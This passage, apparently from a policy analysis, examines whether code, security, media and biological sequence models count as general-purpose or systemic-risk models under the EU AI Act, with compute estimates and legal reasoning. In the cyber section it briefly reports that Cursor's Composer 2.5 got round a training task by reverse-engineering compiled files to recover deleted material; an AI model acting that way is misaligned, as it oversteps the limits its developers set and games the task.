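| Qwen2.5-Coder, if an outsider had made it | Qwen2.5 | 5.5 trillion tokens | 31% | No, narrowly |
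| SERA | A 32-billion-parameter model | 40 GPU-days | Almost certainly under 1% | No |
| RedSage | An 8-billion-parameter model | 11.8 billion tokens | Almost certainly under 1% | No |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 | 5.1 billion tokens | 0.03% | No |

### Could a code model be a systemic-risk model?

Composer 2 may already exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission counts the compute used to train any existing weights a developer starts from, so Composer 2's total includes Kimi K2.5's training as well as Cursor's. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and activates 32 billion for each token. It would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold on its own. If it accounts for only a quarter of Composer 2's compute, 13 trillion tokens are enough to bring Composer 2 over the threshold, and about 8 trillion are enough for Composer 2.5.

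Moonshot probably used more than that, given the figures for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The estimate could be wrong because it depends on rounded shares from the company, but it suggests that an outsider can turn an ordinary general-purpose model into a systemic-risk model. Cursor therefore has a reason to care about the exception for narrow models, which would free it from the safety duties.

Cursor's next model should be easier to classify. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total compute. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the company also intended it for work beyond coding. Such a model would almost certainly exceed 10^25 FLOP and would be hard to call narrow.

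### Cyber capability

The main reason to worry about excluding code models from the general-purpose category is that finding and repairing software faults takes many of the skills needed to exploit them. On ordinary software engineering, specialised models have come close to the best general ones. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Cursor's Composer 2.5 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real bugs in several programming languages. Cursor found that during training the model sometimes used some of these skills unprompted, getting round a task by reverse-engineering compiled files to recover what the developers had deleted.

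A model's score for repairing a known bug is only rough, indirect evidence of what it could do against a defended network. Public coding tests don't even measure engineering very well, as Cursor itself argues. On one of them, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 74.9%, a smaller gap than on broader tests.

The evidence on small security models is direct but mostly concerns knowledge. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models further on a compact set of security material. Average accuracy on cybersecurity tests rose by 13.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Based on the relative gains they report, the smaller model's accuracy rose from about 49% to 62%, passing the roughly 54% that the larger model scored before its further training. *Cybersecurity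 AI (CAI) Dataset* reports that Foundation-Sec-8B also matched a Llama model almost nine times its size, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on security tasks.

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and was never a frontier model, so this doesn't put small security models near the frontier. Many of the tests are also multiple-choice. The one that accompanies *RedSage* has 30,000 multiple-choice questions and 240 open-ended ones. Defenders also need the knowledge these questions test, and a model can have it without being able to carry out an attack.

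The results are more damaging to the one-third rule, which is based on the assumption that a significant change in capabilities takes a lot of compute. Foundation-Sec-8B gained as much on security tasks as it would have from a ninefold increase in size, using 0.03% of the original model's compute. Specialisation also didn't make these models narrow. RedSage improved on general tests by up to 5 points, so it is presumably still a general-purpose model, but under the Guidelines its makers do not count as its provider.

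The systemic-risk duties therefore apply to the large general models that are also the best at coding, provided their training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and probably to the Composer models. They don't apply to Qwen3-Coder-Next, Devstral-Small, GLM-4.7-Flash or any of the small security models, unless the Commission designates one. For a security version of a systemic-risk model, the Commission leaves the risk assessment with the original provider as long as the modification uses less than a third of the original model's training compute, assuming the provider can foresee changes of that size. If the original is not a systemic-risk model, nobody has to assess the risk.

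That matters little while the original models are small. It would matter more for a model like Kimi K2.5, which may have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP but was strong enough for Cursor to build on. An outsider could give such a model security training, using a tiny fraction of the original training compute, and release the weights without becoming a provider. The Commission could designate the original Kimi K2.5 as a model with systemic risk, but it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models even without the security training.

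## Do speech, music, image and video models count?

Large models that generate images or video from text count as general-purpose by default, and so do large speech models that can hold a conversation. Most other media models don't. The Commission excludes models that can only transcribe speech, read text aloud, make music or sound effects, sharpen images, or fill in missing parts of images.

### The tools the Commission leaves out

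According to the European Commission, a transcription model meets the indicative criterion because it produces text, and a music model meets it because sung lyrics are a form of speech. But producing text or sung lyrics does not show that a model can do much. A transcription model can write almost any sentence, but someone has to say it first. A model that reads text aloud needs someone else to supply the words, and the two image-editing models need an existing picture. The exclusion of these four models is easy to accept because they only convert or improve what a user gives them.

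Music and sound-effects models create something new, so they can only be excluded on the ground that they work in a narrow field. In its sound-effects example, the Commission assumes that the model can also produce speech, but only of low quality, for instance because the content doesn't stay consistent over a brief conversation. This is the only media example in which the Commission explains why an ability doesn't count. By that reasoning, a sound model that could hold a coherent conversation would probably be much harder to exclude.

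In *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?*, the law firm Clifford Chance interprets the two speech examples as models that are not general-purpose in practice, but still advises companies to assess each model individually. Calling a product a transcription tool is not enough to rule out its model as general-purpose if the model can also answer questions about the recording.

### Image and video generators

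The Commission is less confident about image and video generators than about language models. It says that they "may nevertheless be considered" general-purpose.

As a formula, the hardware method of estimating training compute is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips achieved. The image generator in the Commission's annex has one billion parameters and is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Its 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, at the assumed peak speed and 50% utilisation, work out as follows:

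N × L = 200,000 × 3,600 = 7.2 × 10^8 seconds

C = (7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23, which hides how close the model is to the threshold. The unrounded estimate is 8% above it, but assumes that the chips achieved 50% of their peak speed. At 46%, the model would fall below the threshold, so even the Commission's own reference model for images could be above or below it.

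Newer hardware makes the threshold easier to reach. At the speed and utilisation the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chips, 10^23 FLOP takes about 56,000 chip-hours, or a little over two days on a thousand chips. Few companies that train a large commercial image generator from scratch are likely to stay below the threshold. Reaching the systemic-risk threshold would take about 5.6 million chip-hours.

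It is less clear which training compute a developer should count. Many image generators use a ready-made language model to interpret the prompt, and that component may have taken more compute to train than the rest. The indicative criterion covers only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, but if the language component is part of the model, its training probably counts too. An image generator whose other parts took little compute to train could then exceed 10^23 FLOP.

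### Applying the rules to real models

OpenAI's Whisper transcribes speech, identifies the language and can translate speech into English. It is almost certainly out of scope because users can't ask it for anything else, even if these count as three tasks.

Voice-cloning models, such as those ElevenLabs sells, use a recording of someone's voice to read a text in that voice. The Guidelines don't mention cloning, but it still generates speech from text, so the same exclusion very probably applies. The risk of fraud doesn't affect whether the exclusion applies.

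Moshi, a model from the French laboratory Kyutai, listens and replies in speech. It is built around a language model with seven billion parameters, which would pass the threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens of training under the Commission's formula. A conversational model above the threshold should count as general-purpose, since it uses language much as a text chatbot does.

Many voice assistants do the same job with three separate models. One transcribes the question, a language model writes an answer, and a third reads it aloud. Only the language model is general-purpose. Because the Act classifies models rather than products, two assistants that seem identical to users can contain different numbers of regulated models.

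Some versions of Flux, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, can also edit existing pictures. Being able to edit as well doesn't make a general model narrow, so these versions count if they meet the compute threshold. A model that can only edit, but follows written instructions, is harder to classify. It can't generate an image from text alone, but it does take in text and produce an image, and following written instructions lets it do far more than sharpen or repair photos.

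World models, which simulate an environment and how it responds to actions, are also hard to classify. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written prompt into a scene that the user can move around in. It meets the modality criterion if a stream of images that reacts to the user counts as video. But its provider could cite the Commission's exclusion of models for physical systems. The argument for inclusion is probably stronger, because the user can ask for almost any scene. A world model that predicts a robot's next camera image from the robot's movements, with no text prompt, fails the modality criterion and is much closer to the excluded example.

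The least certain cases are models that combine several narrow tasks. Suppose a company trains one model to transcribe speech, clone voices, remove background noise and compose music. The company could argue that four narrow abilities in sound don't make the model general-purpose. A counterargument is that the definition requires a wide range of distinct tasks, but they needn't come from different fields. A sensible test would be whether users can give the model new kinds of task or only choose from a fixed list. The company could also avoid the question by training four separate models and selling them as one product.

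The table gives the likely status of each kind of model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP.

| Kind of model | General-purpose? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription only | No | Firm |
| Speech from text only | No | Firm |
| Voice cloning | No | Fairly firm |
| Spoken conversation | Yes | Fairly firm |
| Music only | No | Clear in the Guidelines, but open to challenge under the Act |
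| Sound effects only | No | Clear in the Guidelines, but open to challenge under the Act |
| Upscaling or repairing images only | No | Firm |
| Text-to-image, with or without editing | Yes | Fairly firm |
| Editing images on written instructions only | Probably | Unclear |
| Text-to-video | Yes | Fairly firm |
| World model with text prompts | Probably | Unclear |
| World model without text prompts | Probably not | Unclear |
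| Several narrow tasks in one model | Depends on their number and variety | Unclear |

### Is making many kinds of picture one task or many?

The argument that image models perform many tasks rests on the different uses people have for the pictures. Designing a logo, drawing a diagram of the heart and producing a realistic photograph of an unbuilt kitchen are jobs that people used to give to different professionals. These jobs are also judged by different standards, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. Recital 99 supports this view by naming images and video among its examples.

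Image generation is arguably one task, because the model turns a description into a matching picture whether the subject is a logo or a kitchen. If each use of the output were a separate task, a model that reads text aloud would also have many, including audiobooks, station announcements and film dubbing, but the Commission treats all of those as one task.

The Commission therefore seems to count tasks by purpose for pictures and by function for speech. This inconsistency is harder to defend for music. Like an image generator, a music generator produces new and varied content from a written description, for uses from advertising to film scores, and recital 99 lists audio alongside images. The Commission could reasonably argue that pictures can convey information, as maps, charts and page layouts do, while music rarely does, but it doesn't make this argument.

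On balance, the better reading of the Act includes image generators, because a recital names images as an example. The same recital makes the exclusion of music models less secure than the Guidelines suggest. A provider of a music model can expect the Commission not to apply the rules for general-purpose models to it, but can be less sure that a court would agree.

### Transparency duties for AI systems

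The main harms from media models are impersonation, fraud and sexual imagery of people who haven't consented to it. The Act deals with these mostly through rules on AI systems, which apply whether or not the model inside is general-purpose.

Article 50 contains one set of rules. The Brussels Times reports that providers must design their systems to tell people when they are interacting with AI, and must add machine-readable marks so that others can detect AI-generated or manipulated content. Deployers, the organisations and professionals that use the systems, must disclose deepfakes. The deepfake definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A cloned voice can therefore be a deepfake even though the model that produced it is outside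 Chapter V.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to the same amount.

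Article 50 is much better suited to preventing unintended confusion than fraud. Someone who clones a voice to ask a victim's parents for money will not disclose that the voice is fake, and the parents are unlikely to check a phone call for a hidden mark. Marks may help platforms and investigators later, if the provider of the fraudster's tool complied with the marking requirement.

### The ban on sexual imagery without consent

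The Digital Omnibus goes further for sexual imagery. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, neither ban was in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. The Council and Parliament added them in 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on the social network X.

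The scale of that episode helps to explain the response. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, extrapolated from a sample, of about three million sexualised images in eleven days. It also cites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's research on 181 "nudify" sites, which make clothed people appear naked. Together, the sites averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026.

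A provider breaks the ban if the prohibited output is the system's intended purpose, or if that output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The second condition extends the ban beyond nudify apps to ordinary image, video and audio generators. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) lists measures that count as safeguards under the recitals, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. The firm thinks a provider that relied on its terms of use alone would struggle to show it had done enough.

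For an image generator's provider, these requirements are much closer to safety duties than anything in Article 53. The maximum fine is also more than twice as high, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The ban still has gaps. The Grok images included a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini (UA.News, *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*), and it isn't obvious that such a picture shows "intimate parts". The ban also seems not to cover private individuals who use these tools. Article 5(1a) prohibits use only by a deployer, and Article 3(4) excludes from that term people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Alexandersson (2026) writes the opposite in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, on a Swedish internet-rights blog.

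Alexandersson makes a stronger point when he questions whether the ban covers someone who distributes only model weights. The ban applies to AI systems, and weights alone are not a system. If one person publishes weights adapted for undressing people and another runs them at home, possibly neither breaks the AI Act, though other laws may apply. A finished nudify app released under an open-source licence is still subject to Article 5, because Article 2(12) does not exempt such systems.

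In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to cover both the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which link to nudify tools from pages about named people. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50 of them, including 46 women, were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. This broad category includes eight members, all women, for whom the team found manipulated sexual images still online, and 22 who appeared on gateway sites. A gateway site needn't contain any AI, so a ban on AI systems may not apply to it.

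Enforcement began slowly. On the ban's first day, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudify sites, according to UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for enforcing it. The European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission sent requests for information that day to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. It also opened a consultation, running until 8 January 2027, on draft guidelines for the ban.

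### What exclusion costs

Classifying a voice-cloning or music model as general-purpose would do little to close these gaps. Its provider would have more paperwork, but that wouldn't prevent people from cloning voices. The Commission could also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which could matter if voice fraud became widespread enough, though the bar for designation is high.

Musicians probably lose the most from the exclusion of music models. The provider of a large image generator must publish a summary of its training data, and Clifford Chance notes that if the provider collected data from the web, the summary must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. The provider of an equally large music generator doesn't have to publish such a list, although rightsholders have just as much reason to want one. Copyright law still applies, but it is harder to enforce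 without knowing what the provider used.

Excluding a biological model from the general-purpose category removes more protection than excluding a media model. Media models usually harm people through images or sound, and the Act has rules for systems that produce those, though these rules are incomplete and have been poorly enforced so far. Neither Article 5 nor Article 50 has a comparable rule for systems that design dangerous biological sequences, so protection under the Act depends much more on whether the model itself is general-purpose.

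## Do biological sequence models count?

Under the current Guidelines, biological models (those trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, for biological tasks) probably don't count as general-purpose. But none of the Commission's nine examples of excluded models is biological, and the Act's wording could support either answer. The disagreement is mostly about whether a model that works in only one field can be general, which depends partly on what these models do.

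### How a model learns from sequences

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Biologists write each of the 20 standard kinds as a letter, so a protein becomes a string such as MKTAYIAK. They write DNA with four letters, one for each kind of nucleotide. A model can take in either string as tokens, usually one per letter.

The ESM series of protein models began at Meta's research laboratory. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* explains how they learn. The developer hides the amino acids at randomly chosen positions and trains the model to recover them from the rest of the chain. Training minimises a loss, which for a single protein is:

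L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | visible part of the chain), summed over the hidden positions i

Here xᵢ is the actual amino acid at position i, and p is the probability the model gave it. The loss is small when the model gives the correct amino acids high probabilities. To do this well across millions of proteins, the model has to learn which combinations of amino acids evolution has kept. For example, two amino acids that touch when the protein folds often change together. This training is self-supervised, of the kind Article 3(63) mentions.

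The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, led the development of Evo 2, a DNA model. Evo 2 learns more like a chatbot, by predicting the next DNA letter from the ones before it.

Either kind of model can judge mutations without further training, by comparing two probabilities:

score = log p(mutated letter) − log p(original letter)

If a model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.6 and its replacement 0.006, the score is log(0.006/0.6), or about −4.6. A strongly negative score means the change looks unlike anything evolution has kept, so it will probably damage the protein. The same models can generate new sequences by filling in a mostly blank amino acid chain or continuing a stretch of DNA.

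ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale presented in 2024, also has tokens for a protein's three-dimensional structure and function. Users give the model what they know and leave the rest blank, as Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. Given a sequence, ESM3 predicts the structure. Given a structure, it proposes a chain that should fold into that shape, a task biologists call inverse folding. Users can also request a whole new protein by giving a fragment and some keywords for the desired function. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports one result, a fluorescent protein that glowed in the laboratory despite being only 58% identical to its closest known relative.

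### How much compute do they use?

ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the weights of the smallest. EvolutionaryScale offers the other two only through an API with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the downloadable version and put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times the indicative criterion. That is far too high for a model of this size. They also say that it was trained on 771 billion tokens, which by the Commission's formula gives:

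C ≈ 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about a fifteenth of the threshold. To use 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, the small model would have had to process about 127 trillion tokens, going through the same data 165 times. The 98-billion-parameter version would have needed only 1.8 trillion tokens, or 2.4 passes through the data, which is plausible. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) also gives 10^24 FLOP for the largest version. The number Qureshi and colleagues use almost certainly belongs to that version.

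With this correction, the open-weight version fails the compute part of the criterion as well as, arguably, the language part. Even if it was also trained on 2.4 passes through the data, its training compute would total only about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Evo 2's developers report that they trained the 40-billion-parameter version on 9.3 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter version on 2.4 trillion. Evo 2 isn't built quite like a typical language model, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

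| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, open-weight | 1.4 billion | 0.77–1.8 trillion | 0.6–1.5 × 10^22 | No |
| ESM3, medium | 7 billion | 0.77–1.8 trillion | 3–8 × 10^22 | Probably not |
| ESM3, large | 98 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Evo 2, small | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | About 10^23 | Too close to call |
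| Evo 2, large | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes |

(The token ranges for the two smaller ESM3 models run from one pass through the data to the 2.4 passes inferred for the largest.)

None of these models is near the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training the large version of Evo 2 took less than a quarter of that. Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 480 biological models for the JRC report *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* and found that the EU's shared public supercomputers could train even the largest.

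### Is a protein sequence "language"?

The large versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 pass the compute test, so under the indicative criterion their status depends on whether they "generate language". Hopkins, who advises on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, argues that they do. The Guidelines don't explicitly require the language to be human. The term "natural language" appears only in their examples, which she treats as non-exhaustive. In her view, different combinations of amino acids carry different meanings, as words do in a sentence, so ESM3-large already meets both parts of the criterion and the AI Office would only have to confirm it.

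Biologists and AI developers often talk this way. Hopkins notes that Nvidia has described Evo 2 as using the "language of life", and Ruiz Serra and colleagues write that each level of biology has its own vocabulary and grammar. But a useful metaphor in a scientific report is a poor guide to the meaning of a legal term, and the JRC wasn't interpreting the Guidelines.

Hopkins could have made a stronger argument from the Commission's treatment of code as text. Since the Commission includes code, its idea of language is already wider than natural languages such as English or French.

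Python is much closer to English than a protein is, because people invented it to write instructions that other people and machines can follow. The European Commission values language because it can be used to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and Hopkins thinks ESM3 can do the same with proteins. ESM3 clearly stores a lot of knowledge about proteins, but it's debatable whether its predictions amount to reasoning, and it's hard to see whom it communicates with. A biologist can't use amino acids to ask ESM3 why a mutation is harmful, and couldn't read an explanation written in them.

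The Commission's chess example also counts against Hopkins. Players record chess games in a notation with fixed symbols and strict rules, and a developer can train a model on those records in the same way as on proteins. If every system of symbols with a grammar were a language, this model would generate language too. Yet the Commission treats chess models as failing the criterion because of their modality, provided they can't generate text. It doesn't say whether chess notation counts as text, but chess would be a strange example to choose if it did.

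I would be surprised if a court accepted this reading. It would also have an awkward result for ESM3, because the version available through the API would meet the criterion, but the version anyone can download was trained with too little compute and would still fail.

### Is breadth within one field enough?

Hopkins's other argument relies on the exception in paragraph 20 of the Guidelines, under which a broad model can count as general-purpose even if it fails the criterion. This argument doesn't depend on the meaning of "language" or on compute, so it is the only one under which the open-weight ESM3 could count.

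Qureshi and colleagues list five things ESM3 can do: generate new sequences, predict structures, perform inverse folding, label proteins with their functions, and improve a design over several rounds. Tasks have to be counted by what users get out of the model, so the fact that ESM3 does all five by filling in blanks isn't a reason to exclude it. A chatbot only ever predicts the next token, and nobody thinks this makes it narrow.

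On that basis, a protein generator looks more like an image generator than a transcription model, because it produces something new from a specification. Detergent enzymes, antibodies and fluorescent markers differ in their uses at least as much as logos, maps and portraits do. However, recital 99 mentions images but not proteins. The Commission would have to be willing to extend its reasoning about images to biological models, and it wasn't willing to extend it to music.

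It also matters whether the model performs each task itself. *Protein A-like Peptide Design Based on Diffusion and ESM2 Models* credits ESM2, an earlier model in the series, with structure prediction, functional annotation, sequence alignment and the analysis of interactions between proteins. But for many of these tasks, ESM2 turns a protein into a list of numbers, which a separate component then uses to produce the answer. If a laboratory has to train that component, the task is better evidence that the model can be integrated into other systems than that it can perform the task itself. These are separate conditions in Article 3(63).

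Annex XIII, the Act's list of criteria for designating systemic-risk models, supports this distinction because it separates the number of tasks a model can do without additional training from how well it can learn new ones. The case for counting ESM3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose is stronger than for ESM2, since they can score mutations and propose sequences without additional training, and ESM3 can also predict structures.

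Hopkins adds that biological models work especially well in combination. One model could write a viral genome, for instance, and another could predict how virulent the virus would be. She argues that even a narrow model should count as general-purpose if its outputs can be used in this way. This would stretch the definition too far, because combining models may well make them more dangerous without making either of them more general. The Commission still calls a transcription model narrow, for example, even though a chatbot can use the transcribed text for many different tasks.

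The strongest objection to paragraph 20 is that users of ESM3 and Evo 2 can't give the model a new kind of task, as they could with a chatbot or even a good code model. ESM3's users can choose from an enormous number of possible proteins, but can only ask for some combination of sequence, structure and function. Evo 2's users can supply any stretch of DNA, but get back only probabilities, more DNA, or the numbers inside the model for use elsewhere.

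### Could a biological model pass a test of generality?

Ruiz Serra and colleagues warn that the AI Act assumes the existence of evaluation methods that nobody has yet developed for biological foundation models. They found that well-known models such as AlphaFold, Evo 2 and AlphaGenome are scientifically advanced, but that nobody has fully assessed whether any of them is ready for clinical, regulatory or industrial use.

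Being ready for hospital use is a much higher standard than performing a task "competently", and most chatbots wouldn't meet it either. But the missing methods would still be a practical problem for the Commission if it wanted to apply paragraph 20 to Evo 2. It would have to show that the model is competent at a range of tasks, using benchmarks that researchers designed for other purposes and that often aren't comparable.

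The cognitive tests that Burden and colleagues proposed for the JRC wouldn't solve this, and a biological model would almost certainly fail them. Some of their choices do seem to leave room for biological models. A model needs to show competence in only one modality, evaluators should match the test to the modality the developer built the model for, and comprehension can involve "other semantic representations" besides natural language. But they treat four abilities as a minimum, including quantitative and logical reasoning, and it is hard to imagine how an evaluator would pose a logic problem in amino acids or recognise a correct answer. They also say that some forms of output are too constrained for a model to show competence in any of the four areas, though their example is a model that can output only a single bit, and a protein sequence can carry far more information than that.

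This would be strong evidence against inclusion if these four abilities were the only reasonable measure of generality, but Burden and colleagues say that other selections would be defensible. They also note in a footnote that what counts as a wide range depends on what one calls a task. The Act doesn't specify how broad a task is. ESM3 can perform very few tasks if each is a broad mental ability, but at least five and possibly dozens if each is a specific type of problem.

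Their list of modalities, which is explicitly non-exhaustive, includes text, images, audio, sensorimotor data and tables, but not biological sequences. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says this series of studies informed the Guidelines, so the omission may mean that the people working on the definition hadn't considered biological models, rather than that they had rejected them.

### The case for exclusion

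Qureshi and colleagues would like the safety duties to apply to ESM3, but conclude that under the Guidelines they don't. They think "language" means human language, because the Commission refers to text, speech and communication. They also note that the Commission excludes models trained for "weather patterns or physical systems", which they consider a close match for ESM3. They argue that if a music model that can produce sung lyrics is too narrow to qualify, a model with no human language clearly is too.

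They are probably right about "language". Their other two arguments are weaker than they look.

A protein is a physical system in the ordinary sense, but the Commission mentions physical systems alongside weather patterns, which suggests it means models that simulate how matter behaves over time. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, ESM3 instead learns statistical patterns from sequences that evolution has produced, without explicitly modelling the physical constraints on proteins. The example also fits Evo 2 rather badly, since a genome is more naturally described as a set of instructions than as a physical system. Moreover, the Commission treats a weather or physics model as excluded if it can do only a narrow range of tasks, and someone who thinks ESM3 can do many distinct tasks would say it doesn't meet that condition.

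The comparison with music mixes up the two steps of the test. The music model meets the criterion but is too narrow to qualify. A model without language fails the criterion but could still qualify under the exception in paragraph 20 if it is broad enough. If lacking language were enough on its own to exclude a model, that exception would cover only models with too little compute.

In its answers to stakeholders, the European Commission comes close to limiting the exception to models below the threshold. It writes that the criterion is "not an absolute rule" and that such models can still be general-purpose, but it doesn't mention models that fail the criterion because of their modality. However, this is a summary, and the wording of paragraph 20 contains no such limit.

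Qureshi and colleagues also blame the Act itself for the uncertainty, because it doesn't specify whether generality within one domain is enough. In January 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a paper on biological tools and the AI Act. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the paper found that the framework doesn't easily accommodate foundation models that specialise in one domain. The uncertainty therefore predates the Guidelines, which resolved it in favour of exclusion for most practical purposes.

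*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, assumes the opposite, saying that the EU's disclosure rules for generative AI cover biological design tools. It gives no legal argument for this in its account of the rules. It was probably written before the Guidelines, because it describes a 2023 US order as still in force. It shows how a reader could understand the Act at the time, but it is weak evidence of what the Act means.

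### What did the lawmakers intend?

Recital 98 offers the strongest support in the preamble for including biological models, because its criteria of at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data aren't tied to any subject. Qureshi and colleagues point out that even the smallest ESM3 model, with 1.4 billion parameters, meets the size criterion.

However, size is a particularly poor guide to generality in biology. The ESM-2 models range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, according to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*. They were all trained on the same task with the same kind of data, and the larger ones mostly do it better, so it would be odd to say that they become general above a certain size. Biologists don't reserve the word for large models either. The survey of the ESM series calls ESM-1b a "general-purpose" protein model, although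 it has only 650 million parameters. There, the term means that the model is useful for many kinds of protein research, which is not obviously what the Act means.

It's also unclear what a "large amount of data" is in this field. ESM-2 was trained on roughly 65 million distinct sequences. If the average protein in the set has 300 amino acids, that's about 20 billion amino acids, around a thousandth of the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5. This is tiny for a language model, but it covers a good part of the protein diversity that scientists had catalogued. Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which is a large amount by any standard.

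Recital 99 weakly supports the opposite view. Qureshi and colleagues infer from its examples that lawmakers had in mind a very broad range of abilities that comes from including human language. This goes slightly beyond the recital's wording, since a model can produce images without producing any language, but the recital does name only familiar media.

Recital 110, on systemic risk, mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, including ways that models could lower barriers to developing weapons. Qureshi and colleagues think this suggests that the lawmakers were considering more than models that use human language. But the most familiar example of a model lowering such a barrier is a chatbot that explains laboratory methods to a novice. Hopkins herself says that chatbots might help more people to attempt an attack, while biological models might make the worst attacks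 worse. The recital's wording fits the first concern at least as well as the second, so the lawmakers could have written it with only chatbots in mind.

### The biological entry in Annex XIII

Annex XIII contains the clearest sign that lawmakers had thought about biological data. Its list of criteria, as reproduced by RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, includes a model's input and output modalities, the state of the art for each modality, and "the specific type of inputs and outputs (e.g., biological sequences)". Hopkins cites this entry as evidence that the Act is meant to deal with biological risk, as do Qureshi and colleagues.

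Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced general-purpose models, but nobody can usefully compare a DNA model such as Evo 2 with a chatbot. Annex XIII also refers to a state of the art for each modality, which seems to allow the Commission to compare sequence models with each other. If lawmakers expected it to do so, they must have assumed that some sequence models would be general-purpose.

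The entry can also be read another way. The annex treats biological sequences as a type of input or output, in addition to modalities such as text-to-text. A large language model that can also read and write DNA strings would fit this description, and it would be general-purpose for other reasons. EU courts prefer to interpret a provision so that it has some effect, but the entry would have an effect even if every specialised biological model were excluded. The Commission would still have to look more carefully at general models that can work with sequences.

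Annex XIII applies only to models that are already general-purpose, whatever the lawmakers expected. Qureshi and colleagues accept this. They propose that the Commission first classify ESM3 as general-purpose, under a broader interpretation of Article 3(63), and then designate it.

US policymakers had already addressed the problem more directly. Peppin and colleagues (2025) note that Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set a lower compute threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. NTI puts the difference at a factor of 1,000. The order covered those models whether or not they were general. The EU's lawmakers finished their text after the order came out in October 2023 and could have written a similar rule. They mentioned biological sequences only as a criterion for general-purpose models, which is some evidence that they didn't intend to regulate specialised ones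 separately. But the negotiators were working quickly on a text about chatbots and may not have noticed the gap.

### How firm is the exclusion?

The Commission doesn't appear to have taken a public position on any named biological model. The closest thing to one is a report by Ruiz Serra and colleagues, who describe it as relevant to implementing the AI Act and thank officials from the department that includes the AI Office for their feedback. But the report carries the usual disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. They also say that the Act presupposes ways of evaluating biological models, but this could refer to the rules for AI systems, such as medical devices that contain these models, so it doesn't imply that the models are general-purpose.

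A provider of the open-weight ESM3 can be fairly confident that the Commission won't treat the model as general-purpose. It doesn't meet the compute criterion, very probably doesn't meet the language criterion, and works only with proteins. Providers of the large versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 can expect the same treatment for now, but they are less protected if the Commission changes its position. Those models exceed the compute threshold, and the Commission could include them by recognising breadth within a field under paragraph 20, without any change to the Act. A court would then have to decide whether "significant generality" covers them. It probably does, since the definition doesn't mention human language and recital 98 doesn't restrict the training data, but a court that gave more weight to recital 99 could reasonably disagree.

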